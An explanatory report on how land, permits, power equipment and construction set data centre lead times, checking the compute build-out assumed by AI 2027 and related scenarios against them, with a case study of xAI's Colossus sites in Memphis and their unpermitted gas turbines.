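# How construction labour, permits and siting limit the dates in AI scenarios

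## How a data centre gets built and where the time goes

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The largest ones now being built for artificial intelligence (AI) draw a gigawatt (GW) of electricity or more, about as much as a million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the construction of such sites through satellite images and permit files. Scenarios of rapid AI progress, which set out year by year how AI systems might develop, require sites of this size to be running by particular dates. A reader can work backwards from those dates to when work on the sites must have begun.

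A data centre's size in gigawatts can refer to its facility power, which is all the electricity the site can draw, including for cooling, or to its IT power, which is the part that reaches the computers. Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, so 1 GW of computers needs a site of about 1.3 GW, and a campus with 1 GW of facility power runs about 770 megawatts (MW) of computers. Lead time is the time from the decision to build until the facility can be used, but people in the industry start counting at different moments, which explains much of the disagreement about how long data centres take.

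### From bare land to first power

A developer first secures land by buying it, signing a long lease or negotiating exclusive rights to it. The zoning must allow a data centre, and the site needs electricity from a grid connection, on-site power plants that serve it directly, or both. The developer applies for permits once the design is firm enough to state how many generators the site will have and how much water it will use. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, regard a project as past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. By then an experienced developer has also ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive, well before any walls go up.

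Breaking ground means the first land clearing or construction visible on the site. Crews level the land, pour foundations and put up the shell (the frame, walls and roof). Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, an article for electrical contractors, that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets. Electricians and pipefitters then install the power equipment, the chillers and the racks that hold the computers.

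This fit-out can easily take longer than the shell. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus in four months for Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing. The shell went up remarkably fast because it used prefabricated parts. Late deliveries from a few suppliers then delayed the work by two months, and in mid-December satellite images still showed workers installing chillers for the second 25 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the start. They call that very fast by industry standards, but it was six or seven months later than planned.

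Finally, engineers test the electrical and cooling systems under load and check that the backups take over when something fails. First power, the date the first part of a site begins running computers, comes after these tests. On a large campus, it may come long before the whole site is finished. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would be completed 18 months after its first phase opened. An announced opening date may therefore cover only a fraction of the announced capacity.

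Many of these steps can happen at the same time. While the utility studies a connection request, factories can make transformers and crews can level the land. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) sets out a schedule based on this overlap. The first buildings run on small gas turbines and batteries after about 24 months, the main transformer arrives at about 36 months, and the grid connection comes at 48 to 60. The computers can therefore earn money for two or three years before the utility delivers any power. The schedule is a proposal based on approximate delivery times, so it describes what good planning could achieve more than what developers usually achieve.

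Other steps have to happen in order. Most fit-out work can't start until the building has a roof, and a full test can't run until the site has power. Building also has to wait for certain approvals required by law.

### The approvals

Zoning is the local government's decision about what an owner may build on a piece of land. If the zoning does not allow a data centre, the developer has to ask the city or county to change it, which usually requires a public hearing and then a vote.

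Data centres may need air permits because they normally have diesel backup generators, and some also have gas turbines. US law classifies a site by its potential to emit, meaning what its engines could release in a year, even if they actually release far less. A site that could exceed a legal threshold is a major source and needs a stricter permit that takes longer to get. ICAC (2025), a trade group for the makers of pollution controls, gives the threshold for a major construction permit as 250 tons a year, or 100 tons for categories of plant that the law lists. Other limits apply where the air already fails federal standards. Sites above 100 tons need a separate operating permit, known as Title V. A gigawatt of diesel generators could emit 100 tons within a few hours, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which is one reason developers keep diesel for emergencies.

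Developers can keep a site out of the major-source process by accepting an enforceable cap that holds its potential emissions under the threshold, which makes it a "synthetic minor source", as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains. Minor permits come faster, and data centres and their power suppliers often rely on them, S&P Global reported in August 2026. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then finalising a rule that would drop the federal requirement for public notice and hearings on minor permits.

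An air permit delays a site less if the builder can start work while waiting for it. Federal rules forbid a developer to begin actual construction of a major source without the permit. In May 2026 the EPA proposed allowing work that emits nothing to start before the permit is issued, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*. For minor permits, Virginia's January 2026 guidance already lets a developer start on the building before the backup generators have their permit, as Truthout's *Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers* reports. Such changes don't shorten the review, but they let construction overlap with it.

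Water permits set how much water a site may draw and what it may discharge, and a developer needs a federal permit to fill a wetland or a stream. Federal environmental review requires an agency to study a project's effects before approving or funding it, and historic review requires the agency to consider old buildings and archaeological remains. A data centre on private land can trigger both reviews if it needs a new gas pipeline that a federal agency must approve. The grid connection agreement is a contract with the utility that sets how much power the site will get, when it will get it, and who pays for the new lines and substations. The project waits in the connection queue until the utility or grid operator has studied and approved the request.

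### Ordering the equipment

A site with every approval can still stand idle while it waits for a transformer, which lowers the grid's high voltage to a level buildings can use. In the second quarter of 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the current, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. Later figures vary: Ghosh and colleagues allow 36 to 52 months for a main substation transformer, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* has most units taking over 12 months and the largest over 24, with much new factory capacity due in 2026. In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, a broker who sells transformers says there is no shortage and that he can deliver within 12 to 14 months of approved drawings if utilities look beyond their usual suppliers, but the magazine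 could not easily check the claim. Generating power on site avoids the wait for the grid, but gas turbines also have long waits. By July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW of gas turbines and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Its competitor Siemens Energy quoted three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that smaller turbines of 30 to 60 MW take 18 to 24 months, which is why many developers in a hurry want them. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of on-site systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the factory's queue, which favours companies with cash.

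### Working out the lead time

A simple formula captures how these pieces fit together:

**Lead time = time before ground is broken + the longer of (building, getting power) + testing**

"Getting power" counts only the wait that remains when construction starts. Months a request has already spent in the queue fall under the first term. Equipment has no separate term because its delays count toward whichever branch needs it. Late chillers lengthen the building work, and a late turbine lengthens the wait for power.

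Suppose a developer needs a year for land, zoning and permits, then two years to build and fit out the site, and three months to test it. The developer asks for grid power on the first day. The average US wait is four years, according to a 2026 outlook by the property firm JLL that Lovely cites, so three years remain when construction starts. In the second case, the developer instead orders small gas turbines on the first day and receives them two years later. The table gives both cases, each at normal speed and with the building time cut in half. It assumes that the whole gigawatt arrives at once and must be running on 1 January 2029.

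| Case | Before breaking ground | Building | Remaining wait for power | Testing | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | 12 months | 24 | 36 | 3 | 51 months | October 2024 |
| Grid power, building in half the time | 12 months | 12 | 36 | 3 | 51 months | October 2024 |
| On-site power | 12 months | 24 | 12 | 3 | 39 months | October 2025 |
| On-site power, building in half the time | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 3 | 27 months | October 2026 |

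With grid power, halving the building time doesn't bring the opening forward, because the finished site then sits without power for two years instead of one. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the finishing date. Here it runs through the utility, so shortening any other step has no effect on the date. With on-site power, the critical path runs through construction, and halving the building time brings the opening forward by a year.

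The critical path has shifted from construction towards power within a few years. In 2022 a utility typically delivered power 12 to 18 months after the first request, Lovely writes, which is less time than it takes to put up a shell, so a developer who built quickly opened early. Builders have since become about five months faster on the median project, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), but where power arrives last, building faster does not bring the opening forward. The contractor may bear some of the cost of the wait. Lovely advises contractors to see a signed power commitment with a delivery date before starting detailed design, since owners sometimes ask for a rushed schedule without having one.

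### One year or more than four

Recorded and forecast build times look much shorter than 51 months. Epoch AI dates each large US site by three milestones: the start of visible land clearing or building (construction kickoff), the first sign that the site is drawing power for its computers (first operational), and the earliest date on which total facility power reaches 1 GW. Satellite images don't show computers being switched on, so by default Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, to allow for fit-out, racks and networking. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it moves the date later until there is evidence of both.

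In November 2025, the sites that Epoch AI tracked were expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to 1 GW. The shortest time was planned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Colossus 2 site; xAI had reportedly built its first, much smaller Colossus in 122 days. No site had yet reached 1 GW, so these figures were based on forecasts, some of which proved slightly optimistic. Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass 1 GW in January 2026, but satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the date in March. A two-month error is small for a project of this size, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page updated in November 2026, still reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

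Knuhtsen and colleagues, however, write that a data centre "can take more than 4 years" from land purchase to delivery. Both figures can be right, mainly because they count from different starting points. If a developer buys land in January 2023, breaks ground in January 2025 and reaches 1 GW in January 2027, the project takes two years by Epoch AI's measure and four from the land purchase. The first two years go to zoning, permits and waiting for power, none of which is visible in satellite images.

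The choice of sites widens the gap. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. The range therefore leaves out a project that spends three years trying to get its land rezoned and fails. The included sites belong mostly to very rich companies that want to build very quickly, and some do not wait for a grid connection. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, was designed to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI.

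The shorter range is a fair guide for dating a scenario only when the developer already has the land, the permits and a place in the queue for power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the big cloud companies routinely hold land in several places and order transformers before they have settled the details of a building. Part of the lead time for their next campus has therefore already passed. A newcomer that has only announced a project and taken an option on land still has the full lead time ahead.

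## What AI 2027 and similar scenarios need built, and by when

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real company is ahead. By March 2027 OpenBrain's AI is better at programming than the best human coders. In the faster of the two endings, AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027.

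*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027 by one of its five authors, estimates the computing power the scenario would need. Dean measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that could do the same work. Dean expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the data centre power needed for each H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027.

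Dean estimates that the chips in all AI data centres would need 5 GW of power in 2023, 9 GW in 2024, 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027 if they were running. These figures are rough. For 2027, 100 million H100-equivalents at 0.55 kilowatts each would need 55 GW rather than 62 GW. Dean places about 50 GW of the 2027 total in the US, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity, and gives the leading company about 10 GW. Dean does not forecast how many data centres builders will finish.

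### Where the growth rate comes from

Dean forecasts that computing capacity will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. Chip performance per unit area of silicon rises by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and the area produced rises by a factor of about 1.65. Dean bases the estimate for area on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, and does not expect silicon wafers to be one before 2028. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, used at most 3% of its relevant production lines for them in 2023.

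The bottlenecks are advanced packaging, which connects a processor closely to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive kind that AI chips use. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make, which leaves growth of about 1.65 times a year.

Dean's calculation includes money for the buildings but no time to construct them. The production figures add up to about 105 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Dean counts 100million of them as available on that date. The remaining 5 million equal one month of average production in 2027, so a chip has, on average, at most about a month to get from the factory to a rack with power. The $1 trillion that Dean has the industry spending in 2027 covers cooling and energy equipment as well as computers.

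One passage does imply a lead time of 12 to 18 months from decision to operation. Dean expects the leading company, which until then mostly rents its computers, to decide late in 2026 to build its own data centres. For about $90 billion, it would get around 6% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, which is nearly 4 GW at the average power per chip. The fastest case in the worked example above took 27 months, so the company could probably meet Dean's date only by taking over sites that someone else had already started.

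### What the scenario contains on labour, permits and sites

The supplement contains nothing on construction workers, permits or the choice of sites. In the scenario itself, OpenBrain runs a network of campuses across the US in late 2025, joined by fibre-optic cable, with 2 GW online and construction under way to at least double that through 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say where in the country the campuses are, who is building them or who approved them.

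The only site AI 2027 names is the Tianwan nuclear power plant in China, where the government creates a special zone for a giant data centre in mid-2026. The zone already has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, but the chips to fill it are at least a year away. The site draws 2 GW by February 2027 and 4 GW by August. Using an existing power plant would avoid the wait for electricity, but crews would still have to put up the buildings, and the scenario gives no start date for that work. If construction started when the government created the zone, the site reached 2 GW in about eight months. Epoch AI's range for large US sites to reach 1 GW was 1 to 3.6 years.

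Permits come up in a footnote about February 2027, which lists "cutting red tape" and overriding state laws among the ways the White House could help OpenBrain. The footnote doesn't name a specific permit, and no event in the plot depends on one. Public opposition is a much bigger part of the story. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027 OpenBrain's net approval is minus 35%. But people are angry about jobs and, later, about safety, and no county refuses a data centre.

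AI 2027 treats labour and approvals in more detail only in 2028, when superintelligent AI is directing the work. In both endings, the US and China set up special economic zones where new factories can be built without the usual red tape. In one ending, large numbers of workers who have lost their jobs to AI take very highly paid jobs in the zones, and the AI guides them through every detail of factory construction by smartphone and augmented-reality glasses. To support the idea of such fast construction, AI 2027 cites in a footnote a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, but it takes the remark "with a massive grain of salt".

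AI 2027 names buying, assembling and transporting equipment as the bottleneck for making robots in 2028. It doesn't apply a similar constraint to the data centres of 2026 and 2027, which have to be running before any superintelligence exists to manage the builders.

AI 2027 also describes a way for OpenBrain, the leading company, to get more computers without building anything. The US government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50% but would not change the world total.

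### Working back to the ground-breaking dates

The yearly totals show how much new capacity has to start running each year. To calculate the US part, the table uses Dean's US share for 2027, which is 50 GW out of 62, or about 81%.

| Year | World total at year's end | Added during the year | US part of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 GW | 4 GW | 3 GW |
| 2025 | 15 GW | 6 GW | 5 GW |
| 2026 | 29 GW | 14 GW | 11 GW |
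| 2027 | 62 GW | 33 GW | 27 GW |

In 2027 the US would have to open the equivalent of a 1 GW campus every two weeks. Some of that capacity could come from extending existing campuses or converting older data centres to AI work, so the US could need fewer new sites.

The web edition of AI 2027 has higher figures for the end of 2026: 38 GW worldwide, 33 GW in the US and 6 GW for OpenBrain. With these figures, the US adds about 21 GW in 2026 and 17 GW in 2027. The two-year US total is 38 GW either way, but in the web edition about 10 GW of it has to come online up to a year earlier. OpenBrain would grow from 6 GW to 10 GW during 2027, adding one gigawatt every three months.

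The table below subtracts building times of 12, 18 and 36 months from the end of each year. Twelve months is about the fastest in Epoch AI's range, and 36 is towards the slow end. Each date is the last on which a builder could break ground and still have the capacity running by the end of that year. The final column allows another year for land, zoning and permits, as in the worked example above.

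| Building time | Latest start for 2026 | Latest start for 2027 | Latest decision to build for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | December 2025 | December 2026 | December 2025 |
| 18 months | June 2025 | June 2026 | June 2025 |
| 36 months | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2023 |

Even at the fastest speed, about 25 GW of the 27 GW had to be under construction by 5 December 2026, if the capacity opens at an even pace through 2027. If construction takes 18 months, builders had to break ground on all of it by the end of June 2026. If it takes 36 months, the deadline was December 2024, four months before the scenario came out. Builders that slow could not have added capacity for 2027 in response to anything that happened in 2025 or 2026, however much the AI companies offered them.

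Some events in AI 2027 need computers well before December 2027. The AI that outperforms human coders arrives in March 2027, so the sites it runs on had to break ground by March 2026, September 2025 or March 2024 if building takes 12, 18 or 36 months. Dean projects that the leading company will use an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last. Sites that open late in 2027 would therefore affect the later steps much more than the coding milestone. Those later steps depend on computing, since OpenBrain's research in September 2027 is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

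### Why the delays are missing, and whether they moved the dates

Neither the scenario nor its supplement gives a reason for leaving construction out, but the method suggests one. For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues rely heavily on extending past trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. Computing grew despite ordinary delays with permits and builders, so its trend line already includes delays of the usual size. This is a reasonable defence when growth is steady. It is weaker when the yearly addition goes from 6 GW to 14 GW to 33 GW, because the supply of electricians, approved sites and grid connections then has to grow at the same rate, and the past trend can't show that it will.

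One could also argue that only the tightest constraint matters, so if chips are scarcer than buildings, faster construction would add nothing. That argument depends on the buildings being ready before the chips, which the supplement does not try to show.

Dean expects US generating capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1.28 terawatts (1,280 GW) in early 2025 to 1.35 terawatts by the end of 2027. Over roughly the same period, US AI data centres would need about 40 GW more, which is more than half of that increase, so their demand would be harder to meet than their 3.5% share of total capacity suggests. The national total also doesn't show whether a particular site can get a connection by a particular month.

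The group has since published later dates, although 2027 was never its central estimate. AI 2027 notes that its authors' medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) ranged from 2028 to 2035 when the scenario came out. The most likely single year was 2027. In July 2025 they added that updates to their forecast had made the median for the superhuman coder 1.5 years later, with 2027 still a serious possibility. In December 2025 they corrected a wrongly generated curve and explained that considerations outside their model had already made their medians somewhat later at publication; co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030.

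None of these notes mentions construction, permits or power. The December note does not list the outside considerations, so they could include construction, but nothing published with the scenario supports that.

Later dates would make the building schedule much easier to meet. If the world did not need the 62 GW until the end of 2029, a builder who takes 36 months could break ground as late as December 2026.

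### Situational Awareness and Europe 2031

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a steeper projection in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He gives dates for the largest single training cluster instead of a world total: about 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. The 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of current US electricity production.

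If each cluster has to be running by the end of its year, the latest dates for breaking ground are:

| Cluster | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, 2026 | December 2025 | June 2025 | December 2023 |
| 10 GW, 2028 | December 2027 | June 2027 | December 2025 |
| 100 GW, 2030 | December 2029 | June 2029 | December 2027 |

These building times come from campuses of about 1 GW, so they are probably too short for a cluster a hundred times larger.

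Aschenbrenner discusses permits at some length. He argues that the US has enough natural gas to power such clusters and that the obstacles are self-imposed. Permitting, environmental review and the regulation of power lines can stretch a project from a few years to a decade or more, so he calls for broad deregulation. His schedule therefore depends on political will, an issue *AI 2027* barely raises in its account of the years before 2028.

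Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, adopts and extends much of the *AI 2027* forecast. Its *Compute Forecast* starts from an AI Futures Project estimate of 435 GW of AI computing worldwide by 2030 and lowers it to about 370 GW by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. The main reason is again chip supply, specifically a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The *Compute Forecast* then checks its total against the number of these machines and finds that half of them could support 390 to 430 GW.

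Europe 2031 also puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice what Dean had forecast for the end of 2025. The two figures may measure different things. If the higher one is right, the world needs to add 32 GW rather than 47 GW in 2026 and 2027 to reach Dean's 62 GW. Construction would still have to start by the same dates, but on about a third less capacity.

The longer forecast still requires capacity to grow from 30 GW to 370 GW by the end of 2031. That means adding about 57 GW a year on average, well above Dean's 33 GW for 2027. Construction of the last of it would have to start by December 2030 if building takes one year, by June 2030 if it takes 18 months, or by December 2028 if it takes three years.

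For Europe, the team counts existing and announced AI data centres and estimates around 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. It assumes that developers will complete most announced projects and that European policy will stay as ambitious as it is now. The team concedes that some announced sites may never be built, but thinks projects it doesn't know about partly make up for this.

In an alternative ending, Europe aims for 15% of the world's AI computing by 2031, which is about 56 GW, or 35 GW more than in the main forecast. This part of the forecast does allow for construction time. Because large data centres have lead times of several years "even in optimistic scenarios", the team expects most of the extra capacity to arrive in 2030 and 2031 if Europe decides in 2026. That just about fits the slowest case in the worked example, which takes 51 months and would run from the end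 of 2026 to March 2031.

The team looks for sites in regions with steady low-carbon power, such as the Nordic countries and France. It also suggests old industrial land in Germany and Poland, where some sites already have grid connections of a gigawatt or more. It does not discuss permits or the supply of construction workers, and it is unsure whether European sites would get power sooner or later than sites elsewhere in the West.

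## Colossus in Memphis: a data centre in 122 days

Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the data centre that Nvidia's chief executive credited Elon Musk with building in about a tenth of the normal time. Musk's AI company, xAI, opened it in an old factory in 2024 and has since built a much larger data centre, Colossus 2, in the same city. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, reports that the first Colossus 1 cluster took 122 days to bring online and compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land.

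If any developer could build that fast, the ground-breaking dates worked out above would matter much less. A builder who needed only four months could start in August 2027 and still add capacity that year.

### How xAI opened Colossus 1

xAI must have settled on the site, a vacant Electrolux factory, by 24 April 2024, when work on a new road there began, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* dates the company's arrival in Memphis to June, so work seems to have started before most residents could have known about it. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, sped up approvals and negotiations to suit the company's timetable, according to Converge Digest's *xAI Activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs*.

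Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that utilities told Musk's team power for the first cluster would take years, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. The existing substation beside the factory could supply only 8 MW, according to utility statements collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. By September the computers alone needed 139 MW. The table combines the dates from these three sources.

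| Date | Step | Days since work began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Work starts at the factory | 0 |
| June 2024 | Mobile gas generators arrive | 38 to 67 |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 H100-equivalents running, 35 MW of IT power | 109 |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 running, 139 MW | 131 |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 running, 278 MW | 299 |
| By May 2025 | The grid supplies 150 MW | about a year |
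| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 running, 340 MW | 454 |
| By 11 February 2026 | The substation for another 150 MW looks complete and connected | 658 |

### What the 122 days count

Counting back 122 days from 2 September 2024 gives 3 May, nine days after the first visible work, so xAI could plausibly have turned an empty factory into a working cluster of 100,000 chips in that time. The record gives less support to another well-known figure, the 92 or so further days xAI took to double the cluster. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that figure, but Epoch AI puts the doubling 168 days after the first 100,000 chips. Part of the gap may be the time between installing the chips and having them all run jobs.

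The 122 days do not include building the factory, waiting for a grid connection or getting the air permit. Reusing an old factory saved xAI the 18 to 24 months that Lovely gives for building a new shell. The generators saved less time, because the grid was supplying 150 MW by May 2025. Without on-site power, the first 100,000 chips could have started about a year after work began, instead of after a little over four months. That would still have been very fast, mainly because the building already existed.

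### Turbines before permits

When xAI arrived in Memphis, it argued that its gas turbines were temporary and too small to need air permits. The Shelby County Health Department later agreed, E&E News reports. More than 30 turbines ran under a 364-day exemption, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The exemption let xAI start the turbines without waiting for a permit or first holding a hearing where neighbours could object.

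The number of turbines became public in spring 2025, when aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group acting for opponents of the site, showed 35. SELC calculated that together they had become the county's largest source of smog-forming pollution. The Federation of American Scientists writes that regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but this doesn't fit the company's position at the time that it needed no permits.

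On 2 July 2025 the Health Department approved a permit for 15 permanent turbines. By then the first chips had been running for almost eleven months. Two weeks later the NAACP (2025), a civil rights organisation, and a local environmental group appealed. Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported that they also challenged the exemption, arguing that it would let companies "install and operate any number of new polluting turbines at any time" without approval or public notice.

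In December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board upheld the permit six to one after a seven-hour hearing. xAI told the television station WREG that it had shut down all the temporary turbines at the factory. The legal challenge barely delayed Colossus 1, because the new substations had made most of those turbines unnecessary before the board voted.

### Colossus 2 across the state line

For Colossus 2, xAI used the same methods on a larger scale. Crews began clearing land on 28 February 2025 beside an existing building of about a million square feet in Memphis. xAI bought a former power plant site just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, installed gas turbines there and sent the electricity to Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* mentions faster approval as a possible reason for choosing Mississippi.

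In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, 12 months after land clearing began. The next table shows Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power. The facility figures are these estimates multiplied by 1.4, the default ratio in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* for companies other than the big cloud providers.

| Date | IT power | Facility power | Months since land clearing |
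|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | about 330 MW | 8 |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | about 690 MW | 13 |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | about 1,320 MW | 15.5 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | about 2,140 MW | 24 |

On these estimates, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between early April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 15.5 months after land clearing and one to four months later than projected. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the true value was at the bottom of that range, the site would still have been just short of 1 GW in June, but this is unlikely because Epoch AI checked the June figure against SpaceX's own disclosures and the capacity of the turbines. In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed IT power alone at 946 MW.

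Public claims suggested much faster progress than this record shows. When Musk announced that the site had reached 1 GW, Epoch AI's researchers found only about 350 MW of cooling in satellite images, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX also states that it brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days. By Epoch AI's dates, the cluster came online 233 days after land clearing. The turbines were still not fully connected on 8 September 2025, so the 91 days probably start no earlier than June, more than three months into the work.

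### The Southaven turbines

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would need no permits. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI then installed turbines much faster than it disclosed them. It acknowledged 27 in January 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW. By July state regulators had counted 69, and the plant's capacity had reached about 1.775 GW (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*).

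Mississippi held a public hearing on a permanent plant in February 2026, about six months after the first turbines arrived. In March it approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, and SELC appealed in April. By mid-May xAI had installed none of them, and the temporary turbines, which the permit does not cover, still relied entirely on the exemption.

The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines on 14 April 2026. It estimates that the 27 turbines in its complaint could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source. Without the exemption, emissions at that level would probably have required xAI to get a major permit before it started building. In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI, whose Colossus 2 site then had no grid power, replied that its data centres "cannot currently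 function" without them.

In June the US Justice Department took xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case, according to Jones (2026) in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

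On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state had told xAI they were exempt, but held that the state's view does not bind the court, Stan writes. The ruling does not settle whether xAI must pay penalties or switch the turbines off.

Federal agencies have acted inconsistently. The EPA had already found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. But regulators have not brought a case of their own, and the Justice Department is trying to stop the existing one.

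### Could any developer do the same?

The 122-day figure is for about 140 MW of computers in an existing building. A better estimate for a gigawatt is Colossus 2's 13 to 15.5 months, which is close to the fast end of Epoch AI's range for large US sites.

The best argument that other companies could repeat Colossus is that xAI did so itself. By June 2026, its second site had nearly seven times the IT power of the first 100,000-chip cluster, without electricity from the grid. Cleanview says the strategy has inspired many other companies. Legal challenges have also been slower than construction. The first Southaven turbines arrived in August 2025, and more than a year later the court had not decided whether they were legal.

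Fines alone would not deter a rich developer. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing at the two sites.

An order to stop would be far more serious. Colossus 1 could fall back on the grid when its temporary turbines were removed, but Colossus 2 has had no comparable alternative. SpaceX warned investors that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, The Decoder reports. A developer who took the same approach now would start from a weaker legal position, because xAI had a state regulator's assurance that the turbines were exempt, and a federal judge has since rejected that interpretation. Her ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere,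 but lenders and customers would have to take it into account.

Opposition from neighbours adds to the risk. Gaffney describes a constant drone in nearby Southaven homes, like a plane that takes off and never leaves. A $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Residents have brought a proposed class action over the noise and the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI still expanded in 2026. But the exemption worked partly because few people knew about the turbines in advance, and opponents of the next project will know what to look for.

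The supply of suitable buildings is another limit. A developer needs a very large empty building with a gas supply, space for turbines nearby and an owner willing to sell. xAI found several around Memphis, including a former logistics warehouse in Southaven, but such buildings do run out. In June 2026 the roof of Colossus 2's third building was only half complete, which suggests that the site's further growth already depends on ordinary construction.

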